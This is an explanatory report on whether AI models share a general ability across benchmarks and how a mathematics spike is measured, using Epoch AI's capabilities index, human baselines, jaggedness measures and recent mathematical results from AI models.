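Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. A 2025 model will usually beat a 2020 model at both mathematics and law, even if the two abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, benchmark scores tend to correlate when the models compared were released over a long period.

To correct for this, researchers can subtract from each model's score the score predicted from its release date and analyse what remains. If models released in June average 60 in mathematics and 50 in programming, a June model with 66 and 54 counts as +6 and +4. When Krakauer made this adjustment for the 19 models, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%, though every correlation was still positive. In Zhu's sample, the largest factor's share of the variation common to the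 tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

Both results show that models of about the same age still tend to be strong or weak across the board. But the correlations that remain after removing the effect of release date may understate general ability. Developers may have been improving a single ability over the years, and the adjustment would then remove part of it, as Zhu notes.

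#### Model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar adjustment for the number of weights. Across 4,395 models tested on 19 reasoning and language tasks, the adjustment lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The main argument is that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation before the statistical model took size into account. Afterwards there were several factors, and the largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

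Kearns's other results undermine this argument. The statistical model with the size term also rescaled the scores, because they flatten out near guessing level and near 100%. A version with the same rescaling but no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling must explain most of the change. Ilić and Gignac also found that size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. And if larger models have more general ability because they are larger, the effect of size is no reason to think that ability is an illusion.

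#### Duplicate models and missing scores

Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same model. Counting each copy separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, and got similar results when they removed fewer models. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry, but repeated the main analyses with one entry per model.

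Missing scores are a harder problem because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. A model could be brilliant at mathematics, average at everything else and untested on FrontierMath. Much of its estimated score would then come from average models, so the data might not show its strength in mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had results for only 23.3% of the combinations of model and benchmark. They checked their conclusion on subsets with no missing scores, and two dimensions still explained more than 90% of the variation. But these subsets were small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13.

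Leaving out models with missing scores avoids guesswork but makes the sample smaller and less typical. Zhu could use only 96 of the 548 model versions on the leaderboard.

| Analysis | Adjusts for progress or size? | Missing scores | Removes near-duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Few | No |
| Ilić and Gignac | No | None | Yes |
| Epoch AI | No | Estimated | Combines reasoning settings |
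| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | No | Estimated, with a check on complete data | Yes |
| Kearns | Size | None | No |
| Krakauer | Release date | None in the main analyses | Major releases only |
| Zhu | Release date | None | In a repeat analysis |

#### Shared training data and familiar tests

None of these analyses corrects for overlap in training data. Krakauer notes that language models learn from much the same internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism of reasoning. For example, a developer that collects better text may get more good material on both mathematics and law.

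The analyses also don't correct for developers preparing their models for known benchmarks. Companies now release models with long tables of results, and a company that wants a good score on every test has a reason to prepare for each one. Researchers would have to know what each company trained its models on to separate the effects of this preparation from general ability, and companies mostly keep that secret.

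### Did reasoning models weaken the general dimension?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If such training mainly helps with mathematics and science, it should make scores in different subjects correlate less. Krakauer looked for this change by analysing models from different periods separately, on four tests of general knowledge, school word problems, harder mathematics and programming:

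| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The first component fell from 92% to 64%, but the 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to test the result statistically. Krakauer's comparison with shuffled scores found that, with seven models and four tests, unrelated scores give a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. Smaller samples produce such results more often. The last period is therefore compatible with a strong general dimension, a weak one, or none.

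Adding graduate-level science as a fifth test gives a firmer comparison. The share fell from 92% in the 2023–24 period to 77% in April to September 2024, with seven models in each period, and both figures are well above chance. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise, for example by training models for programming. Reasoning models cannot have caused it, because the comparison ends just as they were being introduced. The earlier period is also twice as long, which gave general progress more time to raise the scores together. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ.

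In Zhu's data from July 2026, long after reasoning models arrived, the first component still explained 79% of the variance. The dimension has therefore not collapsed, but the benchmarks are different, so the figure cannot show whether it has weakened since 2023.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the correlations. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because developers work on all these abilities at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

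Separate abilities can be perfectly correlated. As an extreme example, a product could contain three unrelated programs, one for geometry, one for chess and one for translation. Suppose the first version scores 20, 30 and 40 on tests of these skills, the second scores 40, 50 and 60, and the third scores 60, 70 and 80. Every correlation between the tests is then exactly 1, and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variation. The programs share no code, but their scores rise together because the developer improved all three every year.

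The two explanations look alike in the data because both fit the earlier equation for a test score, with a different meaning for *g*. In the deep world, *g* is the model's general ability, while in the contingent world it is the total effort the developer put into the model, including data, computing and staff. The analysis uses only the scores, so it produces the same *g* in both cases and cannot show which meaning is correct.

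Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts it, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain this, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a general intelligence if each test draws on many small mental processes and different tests share some of them.

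To illustrate Thomson's idea, suppose the mind has 100 small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so their correlation will be about 49 / 70 = 0.70. Spearman's single ability gives the same correlation if every test has a loading of 0.84, because the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70. With five such tests, the first component accounts for 76% of the variation under either theory.

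Thomson's theory and the contingent world both explain the correlations without assuming a single ability. In Thomson's theory, different tests need some of the same skills, so someone who improves at one test will also improve somewhat at others that share its skills. In the contingent world, the abilities could be completely separate and connected only by the developer's effort. The transfer experiments on small models fit Thomson's theory best, since training on mathematics improved performance in some other subjects but not all.

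Epoch AI sees its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on agentic programming, and its models were less exceptional at advanced mathematics. Stronger evidence may be that developers spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability improved everything. But they might be buying those tasks because the training generalises well.

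Predicting one test's results from others does not settle the question either. Zhu held back four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, one at a time. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in the held-back scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors therefore contained some useful information that the average missed, although their advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. But companies want good results on such benchmarks and may train for them, so even successful predictions fit both explanations.

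Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that none of them could have practised. A model's general level should predict its result much better in the deep world than in the contingent world. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual when the training data are secret. Researchers also tend to focus on new tests that the best models fail, and these may not be representative of unusual tasks in general.

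The explanations also differ on what would happen if a developer stopped working on everything at once and put most of its effort into mathematics. Other scores would rise too if they all depend on a single ability, but would stay where they were if the abilities are separate, despite the strong correlation in past data.

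## How is a mathematics spike in a single model measured?

Researchers measure a spike by comparing a model's mathematics performance with an expected level, which they set using other AI models, people, or the model's own average across tasks. The same scores can show a spike under one of these comparisons but not another.

### Comparing a model with other models

Raw percentages are a poor measure of a spike because benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME school competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Both test mathematics, but the first score alone might suggest a spike and the second a weakness.

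The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) corrects for difficulty. It combines results from the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* into one general score for each model. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *s* is the benchmark's slope, and *e* is the constant 2.718… A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

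A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Epoch AI then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

To calculate a model's Math-ECI, Epoch AI re-estimates the model's capability, *C*, from its mathematics results alone, keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the new *C* minimises the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The SWE-ECI is calculated the same way from software engineering results.

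Suppose an invented model takes four tests, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Test | Difficulty | Actual score | Expected if *C* = 155 | Expected if *C* = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics A | 150 | 77% | 62% | 73% |
| Mathematics B | 170 | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| Programming | 140 | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Office work | 160 | 23% | 38% | 50% |

The general score that best fits all four test results is 155, but the results predicted from it are too low in mathematics and too high elsewhere. On the two mathematics tests alone, the sum of squared differences is 0.024 at 155, 0.003 at 160 and 0.024 at 165. The Math-ECI is therefore 160, meaning that the model does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The model scored 77% and 23% on the two mathematics tests and the same on the other two tests, so the spike comes entirely from the greater difficulty of the mathematics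 tests.

The five-point gap understates the contrast, because the mathematics tests also raise the general score. The programming and office-work tests alone would give the model a general score of 150, ten points below its Math-ECI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 and a record Math-ECI of 170, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its SWE-ECI was 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score (164) but a higher SWE-ECI (167).

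Astra's mathematics was thus four points above its general level. On a test where a model would otherwise score 50%, four extra points raise the expected score to 58% if the test has WeirdML's slope and to 70% if it has ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI found that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, four points is about three and a half months of progress, so by the standard of other models, Astra's mathematics is only a little ahead of its other abilities.

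By contrast, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score lower in mathematics than they do overall, although the gap may be closing. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had Math-ECIs within one point of their general scores.

Epoch AI's newsletters give only general scores for newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) say is higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. A general score does not show whether a model's mathematics improved more or less than its other abilities.

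By November, Astra's general score had changed from 166 to 169. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for other models can change an existing score. Epoch AI had also adopted a new statistical method, which changed the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Subtracting Astra's November general score from its September Math-ECI would give a spike of one point, but the two scores come from different versions of the index.

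### How certain is a four-point gap?

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each domain score. For a Math-ECI, a program typically draws about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes. For each set, it takes ten random samples of the model's mathematics results, each of which can include the same result more than once. It estimates the model's capability from each of the about 10,000 samples, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these estimates.

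In the invented example, a quarter of the selections would contain Mathematics A twice, which gives a capability of about 162. Another quarter would contain Mathematics B twice, which gives about 158. The rest would contain both tests and give 160. The interval would therefore run from about 158 to 162 even if the difficulties and slopes were known exactly.

This method can make a score look too certain when there are few benchmarks. Epoch AI requires only two for a Math-ECI. If both implied the same capability, reselecting them would add no uncertainty, even though two benchmarks are very little evidence. Only about eight of the 59 benchmarks in the index are plainly mathematical, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately.

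General scores have intervals of a few points too. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5), and o1-mini scored 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0). A four-point gap between a model's mathematics and general scores is about the same size as these ranges. Checking whether the model's two intervals overlap is not a proper test, because the scores share some data and their errors are related. It would be better to report the probability that the model's mathematics exceeds its general level. Epoch AI's new method already produces similar probabilities for pairs of models, such as a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

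### Why the index cannot show mathematics pulling ahead

Epoch AI warns against using the domain scores to compare long-run progress in mathematics and programming, because all the domain scales rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Suppose the average model improves from 150 to 160 on the general index, while scores rise from 27% to 73% on a mathematics test but only from 45% to 55% on a programming test. The formula fits both changes if the mathematics test has a slope of 0.2 and the programming test a slope of 0.04, each with a difficulty of 155. When the program estimates capability from either test alone, it gets 150 for the earlier model and 160 for the later one, so the Math-ECI and SWE-ECI both rise by ten points even though mathematics has improved far more.

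The index can still show a jump by one model, or a family of models moving from below its general level to above it, but it cannot show a spike that all models share. If every developer's models became excellent at mathematics but stayed mediocre at office work, a typical model's Math-ECI would still match its general score.

### Comparing a model with people

Human performance provides a baseline that stays fixed when all the models improve. But people are hard to place on Epoch AI's single scale, because one number cannot rank them above models on one test and below them on another. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

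In August 2026, other researchers addressed this with a version of the index that has four abilities instead of one. They also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the formula becomes:

expected score = *f* + (1 − *f*) / (1 + *e*^(−(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)))

Here *f* is the score from random guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four after the tests that depend on them most:

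| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, FrontierMath | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because nobody tested recent models |

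By this measure, the profile is very uneven. But mathematics has no separate axis, so the spike is in science and mathematics combined. It may also reflect memory more than reasoning. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, including models that were poor at research. The science tests reward knowledge of a whole field, which few people have. On one chemistry test, specialists with doctorates scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

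The positions of the human groups are uncertain because the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a consistent answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still ranked below the average adult in fluid intelligence.

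Hendrycks and colleagues compare models directly with people by adapting tests that psychologists use for human cognitive abilities. The tests cover ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of those abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. These are the latest published scores, and they predate the models of 2026.

GPT-5 scores the full ten points in mathematics, 4.3 above its average of 5.7 per domain. The mathematics domain tests nothing beyond calculus, so stronger mathematics could not have made this spike larger. If later models improve in other domains, their measured spike will shrink even if their mathematics improves faster than everything else.

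An average also lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces it with a family of averages that penalise imbalance to different degrees. For scores of 100% and 25%, the ordinary average is 62.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 50%, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 40%. Combining a range of such averages lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. Much of that fall must come from GPT-5's zero for storing memories, because a single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero. The measure penalises unevenness, but the same low score could come from a spike in mathematics or from one missing ability.

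### Comparing a model with its own average

To measure unevenness itself, Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, first put every task on a human scale:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. A *z* of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, higher than about 84% of people if scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues cap *z* at limits such as ±3 so that one extreme result does not dominate. The set of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile.

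On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20 out of 15. The human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so *z* = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = +1.99. The jaggedness index *J* then measures how far a model's *z* values spread around their own average:

*J* = square root of the average of (*z* − the model's average *z*)²

Morris and colleagues work this out for two models on two tasks:

| Model | Mathematics (AIME) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average *z* | *J* |
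|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini's mathematics improved between the two versions, but its profile became smoother because its visual reasoning improved more. With only two tasks, *J* equals the height of the mathematics spike above the model's average, so the spike shrank from 1.50 to 0.91.

The figures illustrate the method and are too few to characterise Gemini. A perfect AIME score gives a *z* of only 2.50, so further progress in mathematics would barely raise it. The human groups are also not comparable, because the AIME is a selective competition whose contestants Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Compared with average adults, Gemini would have been much further above the human level in mathematics.

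*J* also depends on how many tasks the profile contains. Suppose a model has a *z* of +3 in mathematics and matches the human average on every other task. With ten tasks, its *J* is 0.90. Morris and colleagues mention an American government database of 232 work activities as a possible basis for the profile. With that many tasks, the same model's *J* would be only 0.20, which would make it look almost smooth.

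### A profile that is both flat and spiky

The yardsticks can give opposite answers about the same model. In this invented example, "typical model" means one with the same general score as R and S:

| Task | Typical model | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 40% | 20 points | 90% | 60% |
| Programming | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 70% | 70% |
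| Reading floor plans | 50% | 80% | 15 points | 50% | 95% |

Model R matches the typical model on every task, so it has no mathematics spike by Epoch AI's method. Compared with people, its *z* values are +2.5, +1 and −2. Their average is +0.5, so its mathematics value of +2.5 is two standard deviations above its own average. Its *J* is 1.87.

Model S is exactly one standard deviation above the human average on all three tasks. Its *J* is therefore zero, and Morris and colleagues would call it smooth. Among AI models, though, it is very unusual because it scores 30 points below its peers at mathematics and 45 points above them at floor plans.

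Comparing models with each other can show whether OpenAI's models are more mathematical than Anthropic's, but not whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at other human work, because the spike that all models share cancels out.

### How faulty measurements create and hide spikes

#### Tests that are too easy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 98% implies a capability 39 points above the test's difficulty, and 99% implies 46 points. That difference of one percentage point changes the capability estimate by seven index points, nearly twice Astra's measured spike. Such a test shows that Astra is very strong but puts almost no upper limit on its capability.

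Harder questions improve the measurement only up to a point. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark measures precisely over only a narrow range if its questions are similar in difficulty, and that varying their difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level.

Easy tests outside mathematics can have the opposite effect and create a spike. If a model scores near 100% on those tests but not on the mathematics tests, its mathematics score can keep rising after the others have stopped. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test in Epoch AI's index. To limit the problem, Epoch AI gives a model a general score only if at least four of its results are between 10% and 90%.

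#### Wrong or familiar questions

The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower three tiers and 40% of those in its hardest tier. A model that solved every sound problem in the lower tiers could therefore score only 57%. Epoch AI rescales the results so that a raw score of 57% becomes 100% and 40% becomes 70%. Without this correction, the best models would seem to stop improving at about 57%. Benchmarks outside mathematics have such faults too. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight other benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

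Questions that a model saw in training have the opposite effect. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's problems but has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. Its score rises from 50% to 60%. With a slope of 0.1, this raises its index by four points, as much as the gap between Astra's mathematics and general scores. There is no evidence that Astra's gap arose this way, but a small leak of test questions into training data would be enough to produce a similar one.

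When a model may have seen a test's questions in training, the usual remedy is to test it on new ones. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen old software vulnerabilities in training, so it built another cybersecurity test from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. MathArena similarly builds mathematics tests from recent research papers.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index can also overestimate a model whose developers prepared it for known benchmarks. If they focused on mathematics benchmarks, the Math-ECI rises more than the general score, and the extra skill may not extend to unfamiliar mathematics.

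#### Unequal computing and tools

Models can use very different amounts of computing on the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, wrote 275 million tokens across the firm's general tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. Epoch AI takes each model's best result on a benchmark across all its settings, so the index compares models at their best, not with equal computing. A model run at maximum effort on mathematics but at ordinary effort on other tests will appear to have a spike. FrontierMath Erdős partly avoids this problem by giving every system a fixed budget, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes.

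Tools matter at least as much. General-purpose models proved far more of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* when they could use Lean. Even the software that passes messages to the model can change the result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra's mathematics looks far ahead of its ability to learn new games if the first score is used, but that gap almost disappears with the second.

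## How even is ability within mathematics?

Epoch AI's Math-ECI summarizes a model's mathematical ability in a single number. That makes sense if a model that is good at one part of mathematics is also good at the rest. Otherwise, a high score may come from a few strong areas, and a mathematics spike may be narrower than it looks. Mathematicians have found large gaps in what models can do, but several closed within months.

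### Failures on easy problems

In 2024, the puzzling gap was between models' performance on hard problems and on easy ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school word problems from a standard benchmark and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and some models' best and worst scores across the 50 versions were 12 to 15 points apart.

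A second test added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, the models had to work out how many kiwis someone picked over three days. The problem included the remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 94.9% on the original benchmark and 77.4% on problems with such remarks, and the worst-affected model lost about 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data and could not reason logically.

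Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) disputed part of this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They argued that the new versions often contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder, and that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its scores will have a standard deviation of about three points. Over 50 versions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 points between the best and worst scores.

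The effect of the irrelevant remarks was far too large to be due to chance. But a remark in a school problem is usually there for a reason, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test how many people would also have subtracted the five kiwis.

Recent models handle simple questions much better, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed, but they are still inconsistent. Their failures on school problems are therefore mostly in the past. The worry behind those failures remains, because models are still sensitive to wording on harder material, such as Yuan and colleagues' rewritten theorems.

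### Litt's case for lasting gaps

In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were better than he was at proving inequalities but weak in his own fields, algebraic geometry and number theory. One reason he gave was that developers can probably generate training data on inequalities more easily. Another was that a model can write code to look for a counterexample to an inequality, while for many questions in algebraic geometry there is no useful code to write. He said that models made a real attempt at combinatorics problems, but on algebraic geometry problems they mostly searched their memory of the literature and added a step or two. Thomas Bloom, who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, similarly told Physics World that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory.

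Litt also thought that benchmarks measured knowledge more than reasoning. Suppose a proof needs an intermediate result that somebody published in 1985. A person who has never seen it must work out that such a result might exist and then prove it or look it up. A model that has memorised the literature can skip that work, so the same question tests different abilities in the two. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had some evidence for this. The mathematicians who write FrontierMath problems rate each one for how much background knowledge, execution and creativity it needs. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or execution, but its scores had no correlation with the creativity rating. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. This may mean that the models were solving problems in a way that bypassed the creative step.

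Litt expected some unevenness to last, because mathematicians also specialise, and few could prove one another's theorems. He suggested that a model is like one more mathematician with particular strengths, and that the few leading models are more alike than people are. He predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of seven, within ten years.

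In March 2025 he had also bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write number theory papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. In January 2026 he still put his chance of losing at 25% or a little more. He conceded in August, after OpenAI announced its ten solutions. No AI paper had yet met the terms of the bet, but he now expected one very soon.

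Litt's prediction about the Millennium problems also failed within the year, at least in spirit. By early October an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links to the solution. The prediction concerned AI working alone, so whether it strictly failed depends on how much people helped.

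Litt was wrong about the pace, but he kept part of his argument. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he had once assumed a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. That assumption turned out to be false. He called the models' best work "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He thinks models still lack many of the skills people use in research, but make up for it by being far better than people at others. If he is right, a model's research paper is weaker evidence about its other abilities than the same paper would be about a person's.

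### Are models mainly good at finding counterexamples?

By August 2026, nearly all of the most famous AI results in mathematics depended on constructing an object with surprising properties. Gowers's examples are the first non-sofic group (roughly, a group that finite permutations cannot approximate), a new bound on Ramsey numbers, and the solutions to the Jacobian and unit distance problems. He doubts the obvious explanation that models have a talent for counterexamples.

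His first difficulty is deciding what counts as a counterexample. Logically, it is an object that disproves a claim about all objects of some type. But ordinary theorems can fit that description. Vinogradov proved that beyond some number *N*, every odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that "for every *N*, some odd number beyond *N* is not the sum of three primes", so Vinogradov's *N* is technically a counterexample. Nobody sees the theorem that way, because the hard part is finding the primes, not choosing *N*.

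In practice, mathematicians use the word when an object disproves something they had good reason to believe. Two of the famous results barely meet that standard. Few experts were convinced that all groups are sofic, and there were already proposals for building one that is not. The Ramsey problem is to find the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all its sides the same colour, however the lines between the points are coloured with *k* colours. For two colours the answer is six. OpenAI's model showed that the number grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. Many people expected slower growth, but Gowers had once tried to prove the faster growth himself.

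He also doesn't think that models have a special gift for showing that something exists, because that task occurs throughout mathematics. For example, to prove that every object with property P also has property Q, a mathematician may look for a third property R that follows from P and implies Q. A system that was good at every such search would also be good at proving theorems.

Gowers is left with the explanation that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many fairly standard ideas until one succeeds. Experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide on closer inspection that the approach was not very new and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. Some ways of finding examples suit this trial-and-error method, such as testing well-known objects or choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works.

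Other ways require judgement about whether an approach is making progress. A mathematician may leave an object unspecified, start proving things about it, and discover as they go what properties it needs. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". Its value grows quickly with the length of the argument. A 12-step proof with ten plausible choices at each step has a trillion possible routes, and a system that can make a million attempts could search exhaustively only to a depth of six steps. Someone who can reliably dismiss eight of the ten choices at each step has only 2¹², or 4,096, routes left.

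Gowers's evidence that models lacked this judgement came partly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. Its answers would describe reducing a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He suggested that the skill might not come automatically, partly because published proofs leave out failed attempts, so models see few examples of good and bad directions. He also argued that a system that can run a huge search has little need to learn to do without one. He proposed penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends. But he expected rapid progress and did not claim that models would never acquire this judgement.

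Gowers also said he would be convinced that models had passed the hurdle if an AI proof surprised him as much as mathematicians' 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem asks how many points of a certain grid one can choose with no three in a line. In the card game Set, which is the four-dimensional case, at most 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without forming a set. The 2016 bound was far better than any before it, and the method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying.

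### What the October release can show

If models were better than people at every part of mathematics, Gowers argued in August, their speed would have produced a flood of results. Eight weeks later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarised the release four days after it appeared:

| | Number of problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
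| Given to the model | about 4,000 | – |
| Solutions or progress | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
| Complete proofs in Lean | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |

Models can do much more than find counterexamples. Nearly four-fifths of these results are of other kinds, including some of the most important. One concerns the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all of these zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to prove any fixed bound below 1. The result is in number theory, one of the fields in which Litt had found models weak nine months earlier.

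The figures cannot show whether the model is better at disproving statements than at proving them. For that, one would need to know how many of the 4,000 statements are false, and nobody does, because most of them are still open. As a simplification, treat every problem as a statement that is either true or false and count every result as a success:

| False statements among the 4,000 (invented) | Success on false statements | Success on true statements |
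|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 839 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 1,600 | 4.9% | 12.3% |

The 78 counterexamples could mean that the model is more than twice as good at refuting as at proving, or less than half as good.

#### How hard were the problems?

The 9% success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. October's longer list may contain harder problems, so the lower rate does not mean that the model got worse. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had neither explained how it selected problems nor shared its failure rates. Reporting the total of 4,000 is still an improvement on August, when OpenAI announced ten solutions but, as Willison (2026) pointed out, did not say how many other problems it had tried.

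The model could achieve more than 9%. OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure, so at least one problem probably needed much more work.

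The model seems to have done at least as well on famous problems as on others. By Leech and colleagues' count, the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI tried all 500, the success rate was 18% on those and about 8% on the rest. If it tried fewer of them, the gap was wider. The famous problems may have a richer literature to draw on, or OpenAI may have used more computing power on them. Either way, problems do not seem to rank in the same order of difficulty for the model as for people.

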